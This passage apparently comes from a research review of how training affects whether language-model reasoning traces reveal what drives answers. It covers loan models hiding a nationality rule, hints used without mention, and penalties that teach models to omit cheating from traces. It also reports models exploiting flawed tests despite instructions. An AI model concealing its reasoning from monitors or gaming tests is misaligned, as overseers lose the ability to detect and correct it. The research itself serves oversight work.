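| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
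| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Here, irrelevant traces did slightly worse than no traces, and the model that wrote them succeeded mainly on short problems. The difference may come from the form of the answer. A path through a maze is a long sequence of moves, so the model can keep computing while it writes the path. In the arithmetic problems the answer is a single number, so the model has to carry any intermediate results through the trace or compute them within one forward pass.

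Even the model trained only on correct traces made more mistakes in its own traces as the problems became harder. The share of its correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of these invalid traces had no faults in their format or arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. Typically, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer could still be right if, for example, that quantity happened to have the same value as the right one.

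An invalid trace can still be faithful, if the model did use the wrong quantity and reached the right answer by luck. A single fault also invalidates the whole trace, so a model trained with 10% of its sentences scrambled fails every time, although most of its trace is a normal solution. Puduppully and colleagues claim only to measure whether a trace is a valid derivation of the answer, not whether it is faithful.

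They also found that a trace can look planned for reasons other than planning. Earlier researchers noted that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities needed for the answer, and took this as a sign of planning. But the training problems always asked about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. Between 89% and 97% of these were steps toward the quantity in the original question.

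#### How far the small models carry over

These experiments disprove the general rule that a correct answer must come from a valid trace, even in models with no incentive to hide their reasoning. However, the rates are specific to these tasks. Both sets of models learned mainly by imitating an algorithm's traces. They started from random weights, so they lacked the patterns of ordinary language that a large model learns in pretraining. In reasoning training, a large model also learns from its own attempts, and developers don't deliberately pair its problems with unrelated traces.

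Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on the maze data and report broadly similar results. The maze result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to models trained from scratch, but the task is still narrow and its traces are artificial. Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating their results directly to frontier systems. The decline in validity on problems harder than those in training is the finding most worth testing in those systems, because people may most want to rely on a trace when the problem is unfamiliar.

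### Traces that people cannot easily read

Some reasoning models write traces that are hard to read. OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and some words, like "overshadow", appeared far more often in its traces than in ordinary web text. DeepSeek V3.2 starts with fairly complete sentences but later drops verbs and spaces, and occasionally adds a Chinese word. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

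Researchers disagree about what causes the odd text. It may serve a function, with words that have taken on new meanings or pack more information into fewer tokens. It may do nothing, and be left over from training or the result of a fault. Or it may be shorthand that makes sense to people who know the conventions.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek V3.2 borrowed its shorthand from people. Its training penalized length, but some of its abbreviations used more tokens than the full words. It shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and a 92-token passage in its shorthand would have taken only 89 tokens with the words written in full. This looks more like an imitation of hurried human notes than a code designed for efficiency. A misspelled Chinese phrase in another trace also suggests imitation. The wrong character is pronounced the same as the right one, a common mistake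 when people type Chinese phonetically, which a language model doesn't do.

o3 is harder to explain. Its long repetitions look useless, and in one case it wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. Traces from before its safety training mostly lack these loops, so reinforcement learning on difficult problems probably didn't cause them. But the earlier traces already used some ordinary words in unusual ways. That is better evidence of gradual drift in meaning, which could make a trace misleading even if it still looks like English. People who stress this risk also point out that developers may have trained other models to write more clearly, in which case their readable traces say little about what reinforcement learning produces by itself. Their opponents reply that this can explain away any readable trace, and that models from many companies, some of them more capable than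 o3, write much more normally.

The interventions in this section could help show whether the model uses the strange words. If researchers delete them and the model performs just as well, it probably didn't need them. If performance falls, researchers could replace the words with their apparent meaning in plain English and see whether it recovers. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test did something similar, but on a 2023 chat model that had not been through reasoning training, and outsiders can't repeat it on o3's hidden traces. Even a drop in performance would need careful interpretation, because the model would not have written the edited trace itself.

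## Training experiments in which only the answer is rewarded

To study how a model came to behave as it does, researchers train one themselves, reward only its answers, and compare its traces before and after training. Tests that use planted hints or edited traces show only how a finished model behaves.

### A loan officer with a hidden rule

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act as a loan officer. Each prompt described an applicant for a $5,000 loan, including their age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. The model had to write out its reasoning and then recommend "approve" or "reject". The researchers generated the applicants at random. They set the correct answer to "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American, whatever their finances.

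A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and using the right format and giving a valid answer earned up to half a point each. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

The model never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, but usually only where it restated the application.

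Nationality did change how the model described the rest of the application. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant was 65 and spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When he was Canadian, the model described the deficit as "a minor concern" and the loan as "a relatively small amount compared to the annual income". When he was American, it described the same loan as "a significant portion of the annual income" and the risk of default as "relatively high". Each trace reads like an ordinary credit assessment, so a reader would need to see both to suspect that nationality had determined the decision.

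This is less surprising given that reinforcement learning can strengthen only text that the model sometimes writes. A chat model trained to avoid discrimination will hardly ever write that it approves someone because they are Canadian.

Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all but one, and the share of traces that used the deciding attribute as a reason changed only modestly. That share rose if using the attribute had tended to go with correct answers before training, and fell if it had tended to go with wrong ones.

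One of these rules approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. The trained model described small surpluses as too thin to support a loan and small deficits as negligible. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted this as using net income, although a reader would not guess the rule from it. The rates in this experiment, though low, may therefore overstate how open the traces were. However, the researchers call the work preliminary and tested only one model, on rules that need no reasoning.

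### How the loan model used its trace

The model still relied on the trace when making its recommendation, even though the trace didn't state the rule. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and had the model make its recommendation again with exactly the same trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite.

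A commenter on the post pointed out that many traces end with a verdict, such as that the applicant is "likely to repay the loan on time", which largely settles the recommendation. In a further test, the model could add to the old trace before answering, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. The figure was about 37% when the researchers kept only the first half of the trace and let the model write the rest. The model could then see the new nationality while writing the second half, and its reasoning usually led to the new answer.

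*Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports the opposite test, in which the model had to answer without a reasoning trace. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Since half the applicants were Canadian, guessing would give about 50%.

These results are compatible because nationality can affect the decision in two ways. It biases the model's written remarks for or against the applicant, and the model then bases its recommendation on those remarks. The model can also connect the word "Canadian" directly to "approve", though less reliably. With the swapped prompt, the two conflict, and the recommendation usually follows the written remarks. If the researchers remove the remarks, the direct connection still gives the right answer in most cases.

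The post concludes that the model can do the work without its trace "most of the time", which slightly overstates the result. If the model applied the rule in some cases and guessed in the others, accuracies of 73.6% and 81.3% would mean that it applied the rule in about 47% and 63% of cases. The post attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format, since the model had always written a trace in training. But the trace may also have made the decision more reliable, by giving the model many chances to register the nationality and a record to read at the end.

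Another commenter said the trace stores a decision the model has already made, and predicted that with longer training the model would ignore the trace, because reading one word of the prompt is safer than interpreting a 300-token argument. Training ran for at most 300 steps, so the experiment can't settle whether that prediction is right.

### Two measures on forty tasks

Models don't need a reasoning trace to tell a Canadian from an American. Yu and colleagues chose a wider range of problems, 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and mark. The tasks include rotating a matrix, sorting words, solving small sudokus and finding points in a triangle. For each task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model with three billion parameters, on 20,000 examples, rewarding correct answers.

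They tracked two properties of the traces. The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after each token and forces an answer. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after seeing only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS( pₖ , p_T )

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. To calculate it, take the average m of the two probabilities, then average the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each from m:

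JS(p, r) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(r ‖ m)

This example groups all answers other than the model's eventual one into a single alternative. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer with probability 0.25 partway through the trace and 0.9 at the end. The divergences from the average, 0.575, are about 0.218 and 0.259, so JS is about 0.24 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probability stays at 0.25 for the first 60% of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is 0.6 × 0.24, or about 0.14. If it is 0.9 from the first token, CIR is zero, because the model could have answered immediately.

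The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the trace. After removing any statement of the answer, the researchers give the trace to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two resulting answers match, and 0 otherwise

A high average SR means that the trace contains enough information to reach an answer without the question. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass even if it skips some steps.

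Training generally raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on CIR or SR. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR was below 0.1 at the end of training, so the model had practically settled its answer before it wrote anything. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

To check whether the traces contributed anything, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately did about as well as the ones that wrote traces, averaging 5 points better. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. This comparison makes the low scores much more convincing because it doesn't involve cutting or editing a trace.

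Some traces no longer contained any reasoning. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, Llama 3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, the placeholder the prompt had used to illustrate the format.

But on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. The 50-point threshold seen on the puzzles therefore doesn't hold in general.

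Even a trace that scores well on these measures can contain invalid reasoning. In one MATH trace, the trained model finds the area between the lines y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model describes it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A reader can follow this trace to the right answer, and the model may well have used it.

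#### A few worked examples beforehand

Yu and colleagues suspected that the models often failed to develop useful traces because they rarely wrote any to begin with. They took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers. These were the approximate scores at the end of training:

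| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

In several cases the scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, which still rewarded only the answers. So whether traces stay informative under this reward can depend on what the model writes when training starts. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. But models learn a method from the expert traces as well as a way of writing, so this gain doesn't prove that clearer traces make a model more capable.

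The researchers also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward, without expert traces. Each addition raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Because a model might earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, the researchers devised a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question from the trace before testing. The traces still improved on this version. However, the extra rewards didn't reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

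### Gains early in training

Answer-only training can also make traces more revealing, at least for a while. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate at which models mentioned the hints they used rose somewhat early in training, then levelled off. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied when training has this effect. They started with two small models that already wrote long traces, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They trained copies on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and mixtures of these. In instruction-following tasks, the response must meet stated requirements that a program can check.

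Their main measure comes mostly from tests with planted hints. A second model, the monitor, reads each reasoning trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. Its score is the share of influenced cases it flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced cases and clears 90% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every trace scores zero because it clears no uninfluenced cases.

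The table gives the average change for the two models on science, code and some general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

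The early column probably overstates the effect, because it uses the best checkpoint in the period, and some checkpoints will score well by chance. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its science score slightly and its code score considerably. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on everything except instruction-following, and then on instruction-following alone, it peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the second stage. But the two-stage model trained for 1,200 steps and the other for 800, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

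The correlation between accuracy and monitorability varied with the model and subject, and was often negative. Checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to put more attention on the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less on the trace while answering. Attention here is the weight that the network gives to earlier tokens when it computes a new one. The gains in monitorability therefore did not seem to come from greater reliance on the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. A model that attends closely to its prompt will mention a hint from the prompt more often, even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer.

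*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a decline under similar conditions, in a model trained on mathematics problems with an ordinary answer reward and shown hints with wrong values only during testing. As training went on, the model increasingly followed these hints without mentioning them, and its traces gave fewer implicit signs of them. The late loss for mathematics in the table is consistent with this result. A model trained only on problems without such hints gets no practice at dealing with suspicious ones, so its habit of mentioning them may simply fade.

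### Which stage of training leads to concealment

Commercial models pass through several kinds of training, and outsiders usually see only the result. OLMo-3, a family of open models, is an exception, because its developers published checkpoints from each stage. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter version:

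- the pretrained model
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces
- the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely
- the final model, after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers

They planted a wrong answer in the metadata of each of 100 exam questions that all four checkpoints could usually answer, and sampled each question 20 times. They measured how often a model gave the planted answer and, when it did, how often its trace concealed the influence.

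Dhoot gives more detail in a post on the same experiment. The pretrained model followed the hint in about one run in ten. It had the highest concealment rate, but mostly because it rambled, repeated the question or answered before reasoning, so comparing its rate with those of later stages means little. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled how often the model followed the hint and lowered concealment to 43%, the lowest of the four stages. After DPO, the model followed the hint slightly less often, but concealment rose above 50%. After reinforcement learning, it followed the hint even less often, and concealment stayed about the same.

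The way the model reached the planted answer also changed. After supervised fine-tuning, it often worked out the correct answer, noted the conflict with the metadata, and reluctantly accepted the planted answer. After DPO, it tended to change a constant, drop a minus sign or reinterpret the question until its working led to the planted answer. Claude classified the transcripts, and the researchers compared its labels with their own reading. On this evidence, answer-only reinforcement learning neither created nor undid the concealment in OLMo-3.

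Part of the rise might come from how the researchers count. Suppose a model follows 100 hints, 43 of them without mentioning them in its reasoning. If the next training stage teaches it to resist 14 of the hints it used to follow openly, the unmentioned share rises from 43% to 50% (43 of 86), even though no trace has become less open. The changes in the transcripts suggest that this is not the whole explanation, but measuring how much it contributes would require comparing traces for the same followed hints.

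*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports improvement at the same stages, using a different measure. It tests how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. On OLMo-3 this benefit generally grew through post-training, and in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version it was highest at the last reinforcement-learning checkpoint.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition, where the correct intermediate steps are known. The study used a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 that writes shorter reasoning, and gave the model from each training stage the reasoning traces written by models from the other stages. All the models were more accurate with traces from the final model than with traces from earlier stages. Only the final model gained significantly from writing out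 steps, by 6.2 percentage points, though this gain did not differ significantly from the fine-tuned model's.

Dalton then blocked the network's access to individual parts of a trace and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking the steps that carried a digit to the next column changed predictions more after DPO and after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, the model depended more on these steps but was not much more accurate. The same training stages can therefore make a trace more useful for arithmetic and less likely to disclose the influence of a planted answer.

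### Models that reason about images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, allow a different test, because the information needed to answer is in the image and the trace can only describe it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to count objects and judge their positions. They rewarded only correct answers, apart from a small reward for the right format.

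"Faithfulness" here means only that the conclusion of the trace matches the answer. A trace that concludes "left" before the answer "right" fails. This is close to a minimal requirement, because a trace can pass without having caused the answer. Even so, as training raised accuracy, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent with their traces tended to fall. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between different sets of training data, so the size of the effect in any one run is unreliable.

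Five published models, all trained with reinforcement learning from the same base, had similar problems. The researchers began each trace with a false statement about the image and let the model continue. Some models still answered correctly but left the false conclusion in the trace. The models that best resisted the false statement were also the most inconsistent, because they answered correctly by disregarding the reasoning written in the trace. One of them, ViGoRL-Spatial, was slightly more accurate on all five main benchmarks when the researchers suppressed its reasoning.

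Commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more consistent, so the drift is not inevitable. But the comparison is inexact, because the researchers could not insert the false opening into these models' traces and had to prompt the models to write it.

Rewarding a correct answer only when the reasoning trace matched it kept the two consistent. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with training examples that contained true and false captions, the model learned to rely on the helpful captions, which was an easier way to earn the reward than working out which captions to trust.

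#### Better traces that matter less

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate the technical quality of photographs. They rewarded some models for ratings close to those of human viewers and others for putting pairs of images in the right order. To see what the ratings depended on, they kept the image but replaced the model's trace with one it had written about another image. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

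| Model | Own trace | Swapped trace, compared with the image shown | Swapped trace, compared with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, rewarded for ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, rewarded for order | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, rewarded for ratings | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models based their ratings on the image described in the trace and practically ignored the image they were given. After training, the 7B models based their ratings mainly on the actual image. The 32B model still followed the trace more than the image, though less than before.

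Training improved the traces themselves. When the untrained 7B model received traces from the version rewarded for ratings, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model did almost as well with the untrained model's traces (0.88) as with its own (0.89). It had learned both to write better descriptions and to judge the image directly, and at 7B either improvement alone produced nearly all of the gain.

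Replacing a trace with meaningless filler of the same length barely changed the ratings of any model, trained or not. Like the loan model, the untrained models followed a misleading trace closely but didn't need a trace to give similar ratings. Swap and deletion tests can therefore suggest opposite conclusions about the same model, because swapping tests whether the trace can override other information, while deletion tests whether the model has other information to use.

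Li and colleagues also tested whether the reward would reinforce the use of an irrelevant clue. They added a neutral sentence to each prompt, repeating it eight times for most high-quality images and including it once for most low-quality ones. The trained model's correlation was 0.89 when the test images followed this pattern and 0.59 when the researchers reversed it. A control model, which had seen the same sentences at random, had a correlation of 0.82 in both cases. The training rewarded accurate answers whether the model reached them by judging the image or by using the length of the prompt.

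### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how difficult the task is for each model. In experiments with edited traces, Jia and Mu attributed 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. Dhoot and colleagues compared how well eleven models could decode complicated hints with and without a trace. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers. On this task, Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from a trace, while GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56.

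Training can also remove a model's need for written steps on a task. For instance, after 20,000 examples of matrix rotation, a model may be able to do it without writing out the steps. Competition mathematics problems are too varied and too long for that, which would explain why Yu and colleagues saw the traces improve on them. The same may be true of Dalton's addition problems, which require keeping track of several carries. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

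The model's writing before training also matters. In the 40-task experiment, tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores afterward (rank correlation 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). The loan model avoided citing nationality before training and continued to do so afterward. Xiong and colleagues started with models that had already learned to reason at length, so the early gains they found may not occur in an ordinary chat model.

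The evidence on model size is thinner. When Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 1.5B Qwen model, most tasks ended with low scores on both measures, while at 7B SR generally rose. In the image-quality study, the 32B model continued to depend on its trace more than the 7B models did, though it was trained with only one of the two rewards. Both results seem to favour larger models, whereas Lanham and colleagues found the reverse. But the same task is easier for a larger model, so comparisons on fixed tasks can't separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

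Finally, the studies measure different properties, which can change in opposite directions. On harder questions, Xiong and colleagues found that traces were less monitorable, while Jia and Mu found that answers depended more on the trace. A model at the limit of its ability may need every written step and also be more likely to use a hint without mentioning it.

Xiong and colleagues also tested the same checkpoints by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and recording whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well with planted hints usually scored well on this test too. For the smaller model, the two tests agreed on mathematics but much less consistently on general questions.

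## What happens when the trace itself is rewarded or penalised

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its trace taught it to stop stating them, but most of the misbehaviour continued.

A trace reward adds to the outcome reward a term that depends on the text of the trace:

J(θ) = E[ R_out(q, y) + R_trace(q, t) ]

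When the reward also depends on the trace, training reinforces the trace's wording as well as the answer it leads to. Suppose a model can't solve a programming exercise but can pass its tests by cheating. Passing adds 1 to the reward, and any mention of cheating in the trace subtracts 0.5. An honest failure scores 0, cheating with a mention scores 0.5, and cheating without a mention scores 1, so training favours traces that leave out the cheating. If the tests had no flaw, the same penalty would do much less harm, because the model could score 1 only by solving the exercise honestly, which gives it no reason to discuss cheating.

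### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

The effect of a trace reward therefore depends on what the outcome reward favours. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn this into a method of prediction in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026). They assume that a model's trace starts out transparent, with the critical steps in ordinary language, and ask which rewards will change that. In their account, the trace reward acts on the words, while the outcome reward acts on the computation that the model carries out by writing them. They sort pairs of rewards into three classes:

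- The rewards are *in conflict* if text that earns a high trace reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high outcome reward.
- They are *orthogonal* if some text earns a high trace reward and also describes that computation accurately.
- They are *aligned* if writing text that earns a high trace reward makes the model do computation that improves its outcome reward.

One of their two test tasks is to track a coin through a series of flips and report its final state. Suppose the coin starts heads up and the prompt lists which of five people turn it over. A plain trace might read "tails, tails, heads, tails, tails". The model works out each state from the one before, so it uses the trace as its memory.

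Kaufmann and colleagues give a reward for writing only in capitals as an example of an orthogonal reward. With that reward, this trace would become "TAILS, TAILS, HEADS, TAILS, TAILS" and be just as informative. A reward for getting every intermediate state right would be aligned, because a model that earns it will also finish with the right answer. A length penalty is in conflict if it leaves too little room to write the states in words, because the model still has to keep track of the coin and must do so in some shorter form. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained a model with such a penalty, readers could no longer tell for certain from its abbreviations what it was reasoning about.

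Their other task involved backdoors in code, which are hidden ways to make a program misbehave. On both tasks they used ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, where a model adapts to feedback in its prompt without changing its weights. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones.

The conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong tendency to reason transparently by default. They think it explains why some earlier experiments found no damage even though the rewards favoured less open traces.

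This difficulty may not apply to every kind of text. In the coin task, the model needs its notes, so training has to find an unusual way of writing them that still leads to the right answer, but if a model mentions a shortcut only out of habit, training only has to weaken the habit. Kaufmann and colleagues say they focus mainly on text that carries the computation, so their results are better evidence about what Korbak and colleagues call necessity than about propensity.

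The classification also requires developers to know which strategy the outcome reward will favour. If they don't know that a test has a flaw, they will see a penalty for talking about cheating as orthogonal, because an honest solution can satisfy both rewards. But finding unknown flaws is a main reason to monitor traces during training.

### Three ways to reward a shorter trace

Length penalties are a useful test of the framework because developers want them anyway, to cut the cost of running a model. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that such penalties will reduce monitorability, and they confirmed this on their simple tasks with a penalty for exceeding a fixed length. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three methods on a wider range of tasks:

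- ThinkPrune cuts every output off at L tokens before scoring it, so outputs already below the limit face no pressure to shrink.
- L1 states a target of b tokens in the prompt and subtracts α · |b − n| from the reward, where n is the actual length and α sets the strength of the penalty.
- A group length penalty compares outputs for the same problem. A correct output gets a bonus proportional to 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min), where n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Three correct outputs of 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens get values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

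They applied these to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They ran the L1 models at three targets, which made 15 settings in all.

Their measure of faithfulness was how well the trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, another language model might read how the trained model assessed one patient's risk of diabetes and then predict its answer for a similar patient. If a is the share of correct predictions, the gain from the trace is

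gain = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

An observer who is right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it has a gain of 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but it did not simply follow the length of the trace:

| Model and method | Reduction in trace length | Gain before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
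| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss came from the models more often giving different answers to the same question on different attempts after training, because a trace can't help an observer predict random variation. Across the 15 settings, the change in the gain correlated more strongly with the change in answer consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

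On the diabetes task, for instance, the original OLMo model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and glucose was the deciding factor given in its traces. After L1 training, when tested with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Prediabetic glucose was still listed in the traces as the main risk factor, but the answers tracked glucose less reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

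The content of the traces also became more misleading in cases where a small change in the patient's details changed the model's answer. The original traces already lowered observers' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 percentage points, and training lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a cue had influenced the answer, and scored this from 0 to 1, much as Xiong and colleagues did. In the scenarios by Gema and colleagues, where the model learns its user's political preferences, no model's score fell by more than 0.08 after training, even with traces up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading remark, such as that most colleagues favour option A, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But the scores of all three L1 models fell by more than 0.2 at the smallest length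 target, 512 tokens, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

These losses took different forms. In Qwen3-8B's shortest traces, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the remark in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B often still mentioned the remark, but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument rather than as the reason for its answer. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

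Kaufmann and colleagues' framework explains part of this. Admitting that a colleague's opinion mattered takes one sentence, so a mild length penalty leaves room for it and is orthogonal. By the same reasoning, the damage should depend on how many tokens remain, but it did not. OLMo with the smallest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 to Qwen's 0.83. The score depended more on how much training had shortened the trace relative to the original model's. This may be because models that have to write much less than usual omit the least useful sentences first, and an admission of influence adds nothing to the reward.

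Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied small models. They trained only adapters, which are sets of weights added to a model, and only on mathematics. They didn't study agents that work through long tasks with tools.

### Pressure that reaches the trace through the output

OpenAI's 2025 results suggested showing the grader only the output, so that the trace is not rewarded or penalised directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this precaution can fail, because training on outputs can still make traces look safer than the behaviour they accompany. This happens through two mechanisms from the theoretical argument. The habit of writing safe-looking outputs spreads to the trace, and training reinforces safe-looking traces because they make safe-looking outputs more likely.

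For example, suppose half of a model's traces discuss a shortcut openly and the other half, the bland traces, don't. The grader, which sees only outputs, accepts 50% of the outputs that follow open traces and 80% of those that follow bland ones. The mean reward is 0.65, so open traces have an average advantage of −0.15 and bland traces +0.15, before dividing by the standard deviation. Training therefore makes open traces less likely, even though the grader never sees them. Wen and colleagues' theorem uses the same arithmetic, but for correct traces instead of bland ones.

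The paper also tests two remedies, one for each mechanism. Together they gave a better balance between monitorability and task performance than ordinary training did. Hiding the trace from the grader is therefore not enough to keep it informative, but training on outputs doesn't inevitably damage it.

Korbak and colleagues point out a slower pressure that acts across a series of training runs. Developers read traces to find exploits in their training environments and then patch them. In the run behind its 2025 post, for example, OpenAI patched two exploits that affected nearly all the environments. If developers find exploits mainly through traces, they will patch the ones that models discuss and miss some of the ones that models don't. Only the unpatched exploits can then earn reward for later models. The developers' choices therefore favour behaviour that doesn't show up in traces, even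 though no grader has scored a trace.

#### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Many reinforcement-learning programs penalise a model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The purpose is partly to keep the text readable. The penalty is normally a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and on average it has the same effect as giving each token a reward of

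−β · log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give the token at that point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.02, a token that the trained model writes with probability 0.5 and the reference model with probability 0.01 costs 0.02 × ln 50, or about 0.08. The formula contains nothing about honesty or cheating, but it makes a sentence expensive if the reference model would rarely have written it.

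Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied the effect in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026). They gave models programming problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. The prompt described flaws in the tests and told the model not to exploit them. Training rewarded only passing the tests and using the right format, and the models learned to exploit the flaws despite the instruction.

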